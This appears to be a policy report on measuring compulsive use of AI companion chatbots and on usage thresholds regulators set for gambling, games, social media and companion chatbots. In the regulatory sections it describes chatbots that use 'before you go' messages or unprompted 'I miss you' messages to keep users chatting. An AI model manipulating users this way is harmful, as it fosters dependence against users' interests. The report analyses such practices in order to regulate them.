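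The classifier results partly matched what users reported about themselves. Among about 400 people with both survey answers and enough English conversations, those who considered ChatGPT a friend more often triggered the broad classifiers and the classifiers for affection and seeking support. However, the survey had no questions about failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep or missed work, so it could not validate any classifier as a measure of compulsive use. Heavy users' conversations also triggered the classifiers much more often than those of the random sample, but the two groups' survey answers differed only slightly.

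In the trial, one flagged message was enough to mark a whole conversation, so longer conversations were more likely to be marked by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will wrongly mark about 10% of conversations with ten messages and 63% of those with 100. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they can look more emotional just because they write more. Phang and colleagues tested a correction that estimates how often a fixed number of messages drawn at random from a conversation would include a flagged one. The pattern across light and heavy users stayed similar, but the heaviest users' scores fell relative to the rest.

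### Chats that users donate

Researchers outside the companies can study logs if users share them. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, and 237 of them donated 4,664 chat sessions containing 464,687 messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the same study in 2026, with a supplement that describes the donors.

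The study's three measures of companionship gave very different results. In the survey, 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe the relationship. Among the donors, 92.9% had at least one session that a language model classified as companionship. Much of the gap arises because participants could choose only one main purpose in the survey, whereas a single session was enough to count in the logs. Still, a provider that relied on transcripts could classify almost everyone as a companionship user.

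Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users. Overall, more intense use was associated with higher well-being. When the effect of intensity was allowed to differ between the groups, its coefficient was 0.30 for people with other main purposes and 0.31 lower for companionship users, which leaves almost no relationship. How use relates to well-being can therefore depend on why someone uses a chatbot. The study can't establish whether using chatbots for companionship lowers well-being or unhappy people look for companionship. Its intensity scale consisted of survey questions, including one about pride in using chatbots.

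Donated chats also give an incomplete picture of users because participants chose which conversations to share and could remove passages. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* reports that people with lower well-being were more likely to donate. According to its text, donors used chatbots more intensely than other participants, but its regression table shows the opposite. Research on compulsive use that relies on these chats may therefore overrepresent the heaviest users or miss them.

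Nguyen and colleagues found at least one of the 14 reliance behaviors in 72 of 114 chat transcripts (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of user messages. Five transcripts contained 61% of these messages. Many of the behaviors are ordinary in themselves, such as talking about one's private life or treating the chatbot as a real companion.

The coders separately recorded harms that they could link to the chatbot, and found some in 12 transcripts (10.5%). In one, a man told his chatbot that his wife was unfaithful and was distressed when it responded by asking for his name. Harm often appeared alongside reliance, partly because the categories overlap. "Emotional dependence" counts as a reliance behavior and "dependency" as a harm, and this pair accounts for 11 of the 25 times that emotional dependence coincided with a harm.

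Finding only one case of compulsive return does not show that the behavior is rare. Only 63 participants had usable timestamps, and half of their histories covered about two and a half hours or less, which is too short to show a pattern of quitting and returning. Nguyen and colleagues also excluded 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, because a character's words may not express the user's feelings. That is sensible for a study of emotional language, but role-players can also use a chatbot compulsively, and their session times would be just as informative as other users'.

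Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three openly available language models could find the same behaviors. For 12 of the 14, at least one version of the detector met their standard, but every version missed the case of compulsive return. In the tests, one message in five contained the behavior, far more than in real conversations. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the messages in which users say that only the chatbot can meet their needs, and wrongly flags 2.5% of other messages. In the test, 90% of its flags would be correct. The full set of chats contained 16 such messages among 12,726, so the same detector would produce about 330 flags, only 14 of them correct.

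### Provider figures on emotional reliance

Two providers have published estimates of how often people become strongly attached to their general assistants or reliant on them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. OpenAI distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Its measure is therefore closer to problematic use than one based on a classifier that detects only affection.

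The estimate is very sensitive to false positives. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some to find a useful share of the real cases, but it does not publish an error rate. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors would make up two thirds of the 0.15% estimate.

Anthropic's figures come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small language model removed less relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe." On the reliance scale, distress when the AI is unavailable counts as moderate, and being unable to function without it counts as severe. According to Anthropic, about one conversation in 2,500 showed severe reliance or dependency, and one in 1,200 showed severe attachment.

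The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "severe" counts as agreement when the human chose "moderate." Roughly one conversation in 500 showed moderate reliance. If the model had also mistakenly rated a tenth as many conversations, about one in 5,000, as severe, those errors would make up half of the severe cases.

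| Provider | Unit | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | users active in a week | potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | messages | potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.03% |
| Anthropic | conversations | severe attachment | 0.08% |
| Anthropic | conversations | severe reliance or dependency | 0.04% |

These rates do not show which assistant makes people more dependent. If someone expresses dependence in one of 50 conversations, a per-user rate counts that person as a case, while a per-conversation rate counts only one of the 50 conversations. The companies also used different definitions. Neither set of figures can be applied to Replika or Character.AI, since people use Claude largely for work such as programming, while companion products attract people who want a relationship.

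More affectionate messages also may not be a sign of growing compulsion, because attachment can grow without dependence. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites a study in which five weeks of social and emotional AI use increased people's attachment to the AI and their sense of its empathy, but not their dependence.

### What the logs leave out

A log records only what happens in the app. It can show that someone chatted until three in the morning, but not that they slept through an alarm and lost a client. Some users mention such consequences to the chatbot, but others may hide them or never connect them with their chatbot use. A lack of reported harm is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. Logs also leave out benefits, such as when a user takes the chatbot's advice and calls a friend.

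Many people use several services. If Maya switches from one companion app to another, she appears to have quit successfully in the first company's logs and to be a new customer in the second's. Neither company could detect the relapse unless they shared data about her. Her phone's screen-time record would capture both apps, but might miss a companion she also uses on a laptop.

Shared accounts can make one person's use look heavier than it is. If a mother uses a chatbot for recipes in the afternoon and her son talks to it at night, their combined record looks like one person using it almost constantly. A provider could look for abrupt changes in topic or typing style to tell users apart, but this would require even closer monitoring of a household that may include a child.

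Private and deleted chats leave gaps that may not be random, because people are more likely to hide conversations they find embarrassing. Providers may also delete old data. Anthropic keeps Claude.ai conversations for only a limited period, so to study trends over a year, its researchers had to use conversations that users had submitted as feedback. Deletion also makes relapse hard to measure. To recognize someone who deletes an account and later opens a new one, the company would have to keep some identifier after the person had asked it to delete their data. It would be better to count only returns to accounts that users chose to keep.

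### The privacy cost

People tell companion chatbots about abuse, suicidal thoughts, affairs and sex, and often mention partners or relatives who never agreed to any analysis. Nguyen and colleagues warn that monitoring for emotional reliance could become surveillance, particularly if companies keep the results as user profiles or use them to increase engagement. Companies have a commercial incentive to misuse the results this way, because the users who can't stay away are also their most loyal customers.

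Automated analysis reduces the number of people who read the text. In OpenAI's platform study, software classified the conversations and stored only the labels. Sharma and colleagues used a tool that groups similar conversations and summarizes each group, so that researchers could study patterns without reading individual chats. Nguyen and colleagues ran their language models on their own computers instead of sending the text to an outside company. Zhang and colleagues let donors remove sensitive passages on their own devices before uploading anything.

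A label can be sensitive even without the chat text. OpenAI linked its labels to internal user identifiers to follow people over time and compare the labels with survey answers. A record that an account is "potentially dependent" could embarrass its owner in a data breach or a divorce case, and it could be wrong. A group summary carries less risk for individuals but can't show whether one person keeps failing to quit. Measuring the patterns most relevant to compulsive use therefore requires a company to follow individuals.

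Providers can intrude less by starting with metadata. Seven of the ten markers proposed above need no message text, and a button for ending a conversation would remove the need to search messages for goodbyes. Metadata is still personal, since session times can reveal when someone sleeps, but it exposes much less than a transcript. Providers could analyze text only for users who agree to it.

The app could also calculate the markers on the user's phone and show them only to the user. Maya might see that she had exceeded her own limit on six of the last seven days, without the company knowing. But outsiders could check whether the markers worked only if some users volunteered their results and answered questions about their attempts to cut down. A mistake would do less harm if it led to a private message than if it led to a locked account. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses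 should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one.

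## What thresholds have regulators set for gambling, games and social media?

Regulators of gambling, games and social media have had to decide where to set a threshold and what should happen when someone crosses it. More mistakes are acceptable when the response is mild, because an unnecessary message wastes only a few seconds, while an unnecessary limit can keep someone from an activity they enjoy without harm. The European gambling standard EN 18144 sets no thresholds, so national regulators and operators make these decisions. The table sorts the main examples by response.

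| Response | Product and place | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Message | slots at an Austrian operator (the company's own rule) | 1,000 games in a row |
| Check | online gambling, Britain | £150 in net deposits in 30 days |
| Check (planned) | online gambling, Britain | £5,000 in net deposits in 24 hours at first; later £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days |
| Check | online gambling, Netherlands | €700 in deposits a month; €300 under age 24 |
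| Hard limit | online slots, Britain | £5 a game (£2 under age 25); at least 2.5 seconds a game |
| Hard limit | online gambling, Germany | €1,000 in deposits a month across all licensed operators |
| Hard limit | video games for minors, China | one hour a day, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays |
| Investigation | TikTok, European Union | no number |

### Messages and prompts

Gambling companies have tested messages on large numbers of real customers. The review *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* lists an Austrian study by Auer and colleagues of slot sessions that reached 1,000 games. Nine times as many sessions ended at that point when a pop-up message appeared as when none did, but that was still only about one session in a hundred.

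Auer and Griffiths (2015), in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting*, tested whether rewording a pop-up message would lead more players to stop. The plain message said only that the player had played 1,000 games. The fuller one added that few people play for so long, that the chance of winning does not rise with time and that a break often helps. The fuller message about doubled the share of players who stopped, from 0.67% to 1.39%, but an operator would have to show it about 139 times, instead of the plain one, to stop one more player. Someone who stops may also come back an hour later. The message also comes late, since 1,000 games take at least 42 minutes at the fastest pace that Britain allows.

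Other messages encourage customers to set their own deposit limit. *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers* (Heirene and Gainsbury, 2021) tested such messages on customers of Australian betting sites. About 0.7% of recipients set a limit within days, compared with 0.1% of a control group. Customers who set a limit then cut their betting more than others did, but they may already have decided to cut down.

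A randomized trial avoids this problem if it compares everyone who received a prompt with everyone who did not. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) made this comparison among 4,328 online slot players. Over the next 90 days, the prompted players were no less likely to lose money than the others, and they did not lose less. Players could choose any limit, so some limits may have been too high to restrict their gambling.

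Studies without random assignment can also have measurement problems. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* used risk ratings from an algorithm that uses customers' loss limits, so any link between limits and rated risk comes partly from how the ratings are calculated, as the paper acknowledges.

### Britain's £150 check

Since 28 February 2025, online gambling operators in Britain have had to check the finances of any customer whose net deposits with them exceed £150 in any 30 days. The rules appear in the Gambling Commission's *Summer 2023 consultation* (2024). The operator searches public records for bankruptcy, court judgments over debts and similar signs of financial trouble. If it identifies a risk, it must take "proportionate action" and record its reasons. The customer can keep gambling during the search, and the operator need not repeat it within 12 months.

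Net deposits are deposits minus withdrawals, so they can differ from losses. A customer who deposits £200, wins £400 and leaves all the money in the account triggers a check despite having lost nothing. A customer who gambles away £1,000 of old winnings without making a new deposit does not trigger one.

The government originally suggested a threshold of £125 in net losses over a month or £500 over a year, according to the Gambling Commission's *Regulatory decisions*. Operators objected that they would have to recalculate each customer's net losses after every small transaction. The Commission switched to net deposits and chose £150 so that the rule would still apply to about 20% of active accounts. It dropped the annual threshold because almost everyone who crossed it would already have crossed the monthly one.

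The £150 figure therefore selects the highest-spending fifth of accounts and is not an estimate of where harm begins. The Gambling Commission's *Summer 2023 consultation* did include data on what people can afford. In a YouGov survey from February 2024, 29% of British adults had less than £125 a month in discretionary income, and another 17% had between £125 and £249. Losing £150 in a month would exceed the discretionary income of over a quarter of adults, though a wealthy customer might hardly notice it.

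The threshold was £500 for the first six months. Webster and Sutcliffe (2026), in *Financial vulnerability checks*, report that operators checked an average of 7% of active accounts during the first three months. This figure differs slightly from the share of customers who reached £500, because some operators checked people earlier, for instance at registration. Operators received 78% of the results within ten minutes, and most said the checks gave them useful information.

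The quality of operators' responses was less consistent. Some reacted automatically to any court judgment, even a single one, which can concern a small or disputed bill. The Commission reminded operators that they need not stop a customer's account because of such a judgment alone. A threshold that is acceptable for a quick search can still cause unnecessary trouble if software treats every result as proof of a problem.

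### The planned checks on high spenders

On 7 July 2026 the Commission announced a second, more detailed check, the financial risk assessment. Credit reference agencies will tell the operator whether a customer has defaults, multiple or significant arrears, or a debt management plan, and will give an overall rating. The Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) gives these thresholds for net deposits:

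| Stage | Age 25 and over | Under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First | over £5,000 in 24 hours | over £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Interim | not yet set | not yet set |
| Final | over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | over £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

The two time periods correspond to gambling binges and heavy losses that build up over months, two risks the Commission had seen in its casework. Its researchers tested the government's original proposals, £1,000 in a day and £2,000 in 90 days, on the bank records of 2,034 gamblers. On a single operator's site, 93 people exceeded the first threshold and 95 exceeded the second. Between a fifth and a quarter of each group did not exceed the other threshold, so using only one would have missed about 20 people. The Commission has since raised the 90-day figure to £3,000 for customers aged 25 and over, without giving a reason in its announcement.

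The income data do not support setting lower thresholds for young adults. About 43% of 18- to 24-year-olds in the YouGov survey had less than £250 a month to spare, compared with 46% of all adults, although a larger share of the young people gave no figure. The better argument is that young customers are more vulnerable for other reasons, and some gambling companies accepted this in the consultation.

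The first stage will miss many serious cases. In materials for its research with gamblers, the Gambling Commission described a customer who lost about £33,000 in three months on an apparent annual income of £8,500. If that customer had deposited the money evenly, at about £367 a day, they would have stayed far below £5,000 in 24 hours, but they would have passed the final rules' £3,000 threshold on the ninth day.

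The Commission will not penalize operators for failing to act on an assessment during the early stages, so even one that finds a problem may have little effect at first. Operators' other duties to look for harm still apply. *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (Tupikova, 2026) reported on 17 November that the Commission would confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year.

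### What the pilot showed

Before deciding, the Commission ran a pilot with the largest operators and three credit reference agencies. The agencies could assess 97% of the customers above the thresholds without asking them for documents, compared with the 80% the government had expected in 2023. Fewer than 3% of accounts would need an assessment under the final rules. If 3% of those required documents from the customer, that would be about 0.09% of all accounts, which matches the Commission's figure of less than one in 1,000.

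High-spending customers were also two to four times as likely as the wider population to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted on a debt in the previous year. These figures support checking their finances but don't show that gambling caused the debts. The pilot made no changes to customers' accounts, so it could test whether the agencies could supply the data but not whether assessments reduce harm.

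### Objections from both sides

Most of the 1,965 written responses on these checks came from members of the public, many of whom rejected the idea entirely. According to the Gambling Commission's *Summer 2023 consultation*, they valued the freedom to spend their own money, worried about privacy and feared damage to horse racing. Some said a daily cup of coffee could cost more than the threshold for the smaller check. The arithmetic is roughly right, since the threshold of £150 over 30 days is £5 a day, but the comparison ignores the chance that gambling losses will escalate.

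People who write to a regulator tend to have strong opinions, but a research company also surveyed 1,000 online gamblers for the Commission. In that survey, 74% supported the proposals and 7% opposed them. Support was lower among people with higher problem gambling scores and those with more gambling accounts, so some of the people most likely to need help may be the most reluctant to accept it.

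The industry argues that intrusive checks will drive customers to illegal sites. Sledge (2026), in *Gambling reform plan sparks outrage as two-thirds of punters vow to revolt*, reports that 65% of more than 2,000 bettors surveyed by the Betting and Gaming Council, a trade body, said they would refuse to provide documents such as bank statements. But under the new assessments, operators should need documents for fewer than one account in 1,000. Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, replies for the Commission that many operators already ask for documents and that the assessments should reduce such requests. That is plausible, though it depends on operators giving up their existing checks.

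Another objection is that the data are inconsistent. *Data inconsistences and ‘self-harm on an immense scale’* (Evans, 2026) reports complaints that the Commission has not solved this problem. Two agencies can hold different records on the same person, so the result may depend on which agency an operator uses. Rhodes accepts that records differ but says the differences mostly lead agencies to underestimate a customer's difficulties or reflect delays in updating records. Operators also want to know how recent and severe a debt problem is, and the Commission has promised to help refine this information.

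Charities make the opposite complaint, that the final threshold of £3,000 in 90 days is too high. Heffron, of the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, argues that it will leave many people's gambling unaffected, although many who gamble less than £1,000 a month are probably experiencing harm. Rhodes replies that credit data are sensitive, so operators should see them only when spending is high. Operators must still monitor everyone else for other signs of harm, including time spent gambling.

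### Who crosses the £150 line?

Most gamblers spend too little to come near any of these thresholds. In *Across the Bettor-Verse*, Ghaharian, Peterson and colleagues (2025) examined the 2022 bank records of 650,502 British gamblers. The median gambler made 14 deposits in the year, and the typical payment was £10. Someone who made 14 deposits of £10 would deposit £140 in a year, less than the rule allows in 30 days.

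Working at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, Ghaharian and two colleagues then used bank records from more than 243,000 gamblers to study the £150 check. The university reports that nearly a quarter of the gamblers would trigger it and that this group accounts for about 92% of all the spending. Average spending over the year was just over £1,800, but the median was only £108, according to *A quarter would trigger the UK’s gambling financial risk check, study finds* (Spears, 2026).

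The result is close to the Commission's estimate of 20%, though the two are not directly comparable because the Commission counts accounts and the study counts people. A person can deposit £300 a month across three sites, £100 on each, without reaching £150 on any of them.

Spears also reports that about half of those above the threshold were "diversified spenders," whose gambling seemed proportionate to their income and who also spent money on travel, restaurants and the like. The other two groups showed more signs of financial risk. A £150 threshold therefore captures nearly all the money but does not identify which customers are in trouble. That is tolerable when crossing the threshold leads only to a records search, but it would make the threshold a poor basis for closing accounts.

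Regulators could instead look for the amount that best separates harmed from unharmed gamblers. *Striving Towards National Lower-Risk Gambling Guidelines* did this with a sample of Swedish gamblers, using Youden's index. The index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a threshold no better than chance scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. A threshold of 2,000 kronor wagered in a month scored 0.48 or 0.40, depending on how many harms a person had to report to count as harmed. A threshold of 5% of income scored 0.43 or 0.29.

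Adjusting for income surprisingly did not help, even though flat amounts are usually criticized for ignoring what people can afford. The result may be specific to this sample, and wagers differ from net deposits because players can bet their winnings again. The Swedish threshold would also produce many false alarms. In the better of its two results, it flagged 69% of the harmed gamblers and 21% of the others. At those rates, if 100 people in 1,000 had been harmed, it would flag 69 of them and 189 people who had not been harmed.

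### Limits on stakes, speed and deposits

A hard limit applies to everyone, so the regulator does not have to identify who is gambling harmfully. Since April 2025, the maximum stake on an online slot game in Britain has been £5, and since May 2025 it has been £2 for adults under 25. Each game must last at least 2.5 seconds, so a player can start at most 1,440 games an hour and, at £5 a game, stake up to £7,200. If the game pays back 96% of stakes on average, the expected loss at that rate is £288 an hour, or about £115 for someone limited to £2.

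These limits slow losses but do not cap them. At the maximum pace, an older player would lose £150 in about half an hour on average. Germany is much stricter. It caps stakes at €1 and requires games to average at least five seconds, which reduces the expected loss to about €29 an hour at the same payback rate.

Britain has also restricted features that make play faster or losses less obvious. Since January 2025, each round of other online casino games has had to last at least five seconds, and operators may no longer offer automatic play on any online gambling product. The Commission also addressed losses disguised as wins by extending to these games a ban on celebrating payouts no larger than the stake.

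*The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* describes several limits on the total a customer can deposit or lose, as they stood when the study was written. Germany's limit of €1,000 a month applies across licensed operators, so a customer cannot avoid it by opening an account with another. Customers who prove they can afford it may get a higher limit. Belgium set a limit of €200 a week on each website, also with exemptions. Finland's state monopoly capped losses on online slots at €2,000 a month. Norway's state operator allowed online losses of up to 10,000 kroner a month, about $1,000, according to *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*.

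Since October 2024, Dutch gambling operators have had to check a customer's finances before accepting more than €700 in deposits a month, or €300 from someone under 24. The plan was also for operators to refuse deposits above 30% of income. In 2025 the Dutch gambling regulator reported that the share of accounts losing more than €1,000 a month had fallen from 4% to 1%. This is a far larger change than any message has produced, but the figures are for accounts rather than people. The limit applies to each operator separately, so some customers may have spread their gambling over several accounts. Others may have moved to illegal sites.

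Such limits are costly for companies because a few customers provide so much of their revenue. If a quarter of gamblers provide 92% of spending, a limit that affects only the heaviest spenders can still remove a large share of revenue. This is a reason to expect the industry to resist limits and to be skeptical of thresholds that companies choose for themselves.

### Playtime limits for minors

China has set the best-known numerical limits on games. From November 2019, people under 18 could play online games for 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. The rules also capped their spending. In September 2021 the government reduced their playing time to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. This cut the maximum in a week without public holidays from ten and a half hours to three.

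Zendle and colleagues (2023) tested the 2019 limits in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. They analyzed 7.04 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion gaming profiles in China. After the rules took effect, a profile was 1.14 times as likely as before to show heavy play in a given week. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything smaller than a doubling as unimportant, so they did not conclude that the rules had made matters worse.

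The main limitation is that the data did not identify minors. If minors made up 10% of heavy players and the rules halved their number, the total would fall by only 5%, and a small rise in play among adults could hide the drop. The study also measured play per profile, not per person. Profiles averaged about three hours of play over the whole period, which suggests that many belonged to people who tried a game briefly or played several. The study is therefore evidence against a large reduction in heavy play overall, but it could have missed a real effect on children.

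It also does not cover the stricter 2021 rules. A Chinese industry report claimed in November 2022 that more than 75% of young players played for less than three hours a week and that gaming addiction among minors was basically solved. The industry had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Children who play on a parent's account would also make the rules look more effective than they are.

From 2011, South Korea barred children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m., a limit based only on the time of day. The government announced in 2021 that it would abolish the ban, which ended at the start of 2022. By then many children were playing on phones, which the ban did not cover. Parents can still ask game companies to block their children from playing during hours the parents choose.

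### TikTok and the missing number

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026), the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to do either properly. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations, and said TikTok had disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it.

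The European Commission gave no cutoff for either indicator. The act does not require one, because the Commission alleges that TikTok failed to assess and reduce a risk, not that any user spent too long on the app. Negreiro and Anaç (2026) explain in *Addictive design on online platforms* that the term "addictive design" does not appear in the act. The Commission relies instead on the act's provisions about risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being.

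A numerical threshold would be hard to choose. Negreiro and Anaç report that people spend an average of 137 minutes a day on TikTok and open it about eight times. They describe more than three hours a day on online platforms as excessive, but evidence from games and Facebook suggests that total time is a poor guide to problems. Night use is a more promising measure, but an average would not be enough. If minors averaged ten minutes a night on the app, all of them might be scrolling briefly, or one in ten might be staying up for 100 minutes. TikTok would need to examine the distribution, and children who gave a false age would be missing from it.

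The Commission considered TikTok's time-management tools ineffective because they are easy to dismiss, and its parental controls inadequate because parents need time and skill to set them up. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks, including at night, and changing the recommendation system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

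If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Negreiro and Anaç give an estimate of over €30 billion for TikTok's 2025 turnover, which would make the maximum fine at least €1.8 billion. Stokel-Walker instead applies the percentage to TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion that year. The maximum would then be about $11 billion.

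The case was still open in November 2026, when the European Commission issued further preliminary findings in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. They concern "rabbit holes," in which the feed keeps showing similar videos, including distressing ones. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that regulators want TikTok to give more weight to users' stated preferences and stop using viewing time to choose recommendations. TikTok called these findings inaccurate too, and it can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

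Virginia passed a law in 2025 that sets a default limit of one hour a day on each social media app for children under 16, which parents can raise or lower. The trade association NetChoice sued to block it. The limit is easy to understand and check, but it treats an hour of messaging friends after school the same as an hour of watching videos at two in the morning.

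## What limits have regulators set for companion chatbots?

The main rules for companion chatbots are much newer than those for gambling, and none of them limits how many hours adults can use a chatbot. Lawmakers have either required a message after a period of use or prohibited features they expect to make people dependent. China has done both, and the effect of its rules depends heavily on their exact wording.

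### China's two-hour reminder

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services. The measures took effect on 15 July and cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they involve no such interaction. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated all 32 articles in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

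Article 18 requires providers to remind users to watch their time on the service after every two hours of continuous use, either in a pop-up or in the conversation. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) links the reminder to signs of dependence, but Article 18 applies it to all users. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published in December was firmer because it required providers to remind users to pause. The final version requires only a reminder about time, though it makes clear that the reminder must repeat.

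Article 18 also requires a prominent warning when a provider finds that a user is becoming overdependent or addicted. It doesn't define either condition or set a threshold. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, expected national standards to supply these details, since numerical thresholds are hard to define in a general document.

The required warning states that the replies come from AI. This could help someone who has begun to believe the chatbot is a person, but Ruth, who chats until three in the morning, presumably knows it is a program. Reminding her does not address her lost sleep or her failed attempts to stop.

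The draft would have required providers to assess how dependent each user was and intervene in cases of addiction. The final measures drop the explicit duty to assess, but providers must still be able to warn of overdependence. Dropping the duty may reduce intrusive monitoring, although it also gives companies less reason to look for problems they would then have to act on.

### China's ban on inducing dependence

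Article 8 prohibits excessively catering to users and inducing emotional dependence or addiction, but translators disagree about whether a violation also requires damage to the user's real relationships. Latham & Watkins put "and" before the words about relationships, while Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* puts "or." The Chinese clause, reproduced in Guo (2026), *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, has only a comma there. If damage is required, a regulator would need evidence about a user's life outside the app. Otherwise, a user's attachment could count against the company even if the user is happy.

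Two other articles are easier to apply. Article 10 forbids providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Investigators could check internal documents for such goals. Article 19 requires an easy exit and forbids providers from obstructing a user who asks to leave, for instance by continuing the conversation. It seems to prohibit the "before you go" messages that kept people chatting in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. A regulator could test this by saying goodbye to a chatbot many times and recording the replies.

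The draft measures allowed emotional companionship for anyone under 18 with a guardian's consent, but Article 14 of the final version prohibits virtual partners, virtual relatives and other virtual intimate relationships for all minors, even with a guardian's consent. Other services covered by the measures need a guardian's consent for children under 14.

Providers must also offer a minors' mode with optional time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive risk alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block characters and restrict spending. The measures do not specify a number of hours, but some companies have set their own limits. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (Zhong, 2026) reports that some platforms lock minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. According to Just Security, the minors' mode on ByteDance's companion app Maoxiang offers only four characters, all teachers or homework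 helpers. Children can get around such restrictions by registering with an adult's identity or phone number.

The final measures also include fines, which the draft did not. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if someone's life or health is harmed. These sums are trivial for a large technology company, and the power to order a service to stop is a much greater threat.

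### Three hours in California and New York

California's SB 243, signed on 13 October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to send reminders at least every three hours during "continuing" interactions, but only to users they know to be minors (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Each reminder must tell the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Because the rule depends on what the operator knows, it need not send reminders to a 16-year-old who claims to be 20 unless it learns the user's real age.

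The law defines a companion chatbot as a system capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship across several interactions, so a general assistant can qualify. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity are exempt, as are video game characters that can discuss only the game and cannot talk about mental health, self-harm or sex. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

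New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, covers users of every age. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human, but it does not have to mention time or suggest a break. An official announcement, reprinted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, nevertheless lists these notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use."

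New York's law counts time from the start of an interaction but, as Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out, does not specify when one interaction ends and the next begins. California's law has the same gap. China's measures also do not specify how long a pause must be to restart the count of "continuous use."

### The ban that California dropped

The first versions of SB 243 went further. They would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions." The second half of that phrase is close to the definition of a variable-ratio schedule. The same clause covered "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates." In those versions, both the clause and the three-hour notice applied to adults as well as children.

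The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) records the April arguments over the clause. The state branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported it and compared such rewards with the "variable reward" mechanisms of other digital products. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the clause restricted speech. It would survive in court only if the state had a compelling reason for it and had drawn it narrowly. The group doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify limiting what all adults could experience.

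The clause was still in the bill in July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) illustrates it with unprompted messages such as "I miss you," which can make users feel guilty for staying away. The 4 September version no longer contained the clause, and its three-hour reminder applied only to users known to be minors. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) acknowledges that the amendments "significantly narrow" the bill but does not explain why the clause was deleted.

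Free speech concerns are one possible reason the clause was deleted, but the September analysis still includes the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to it, so the analysis does not show that the objection was decisive. Business groups also opposed the bill, but their letter in the July analysis focuses instead on the broad definition of a companion chatbot, the notices, the audits and individuals' right to sue.

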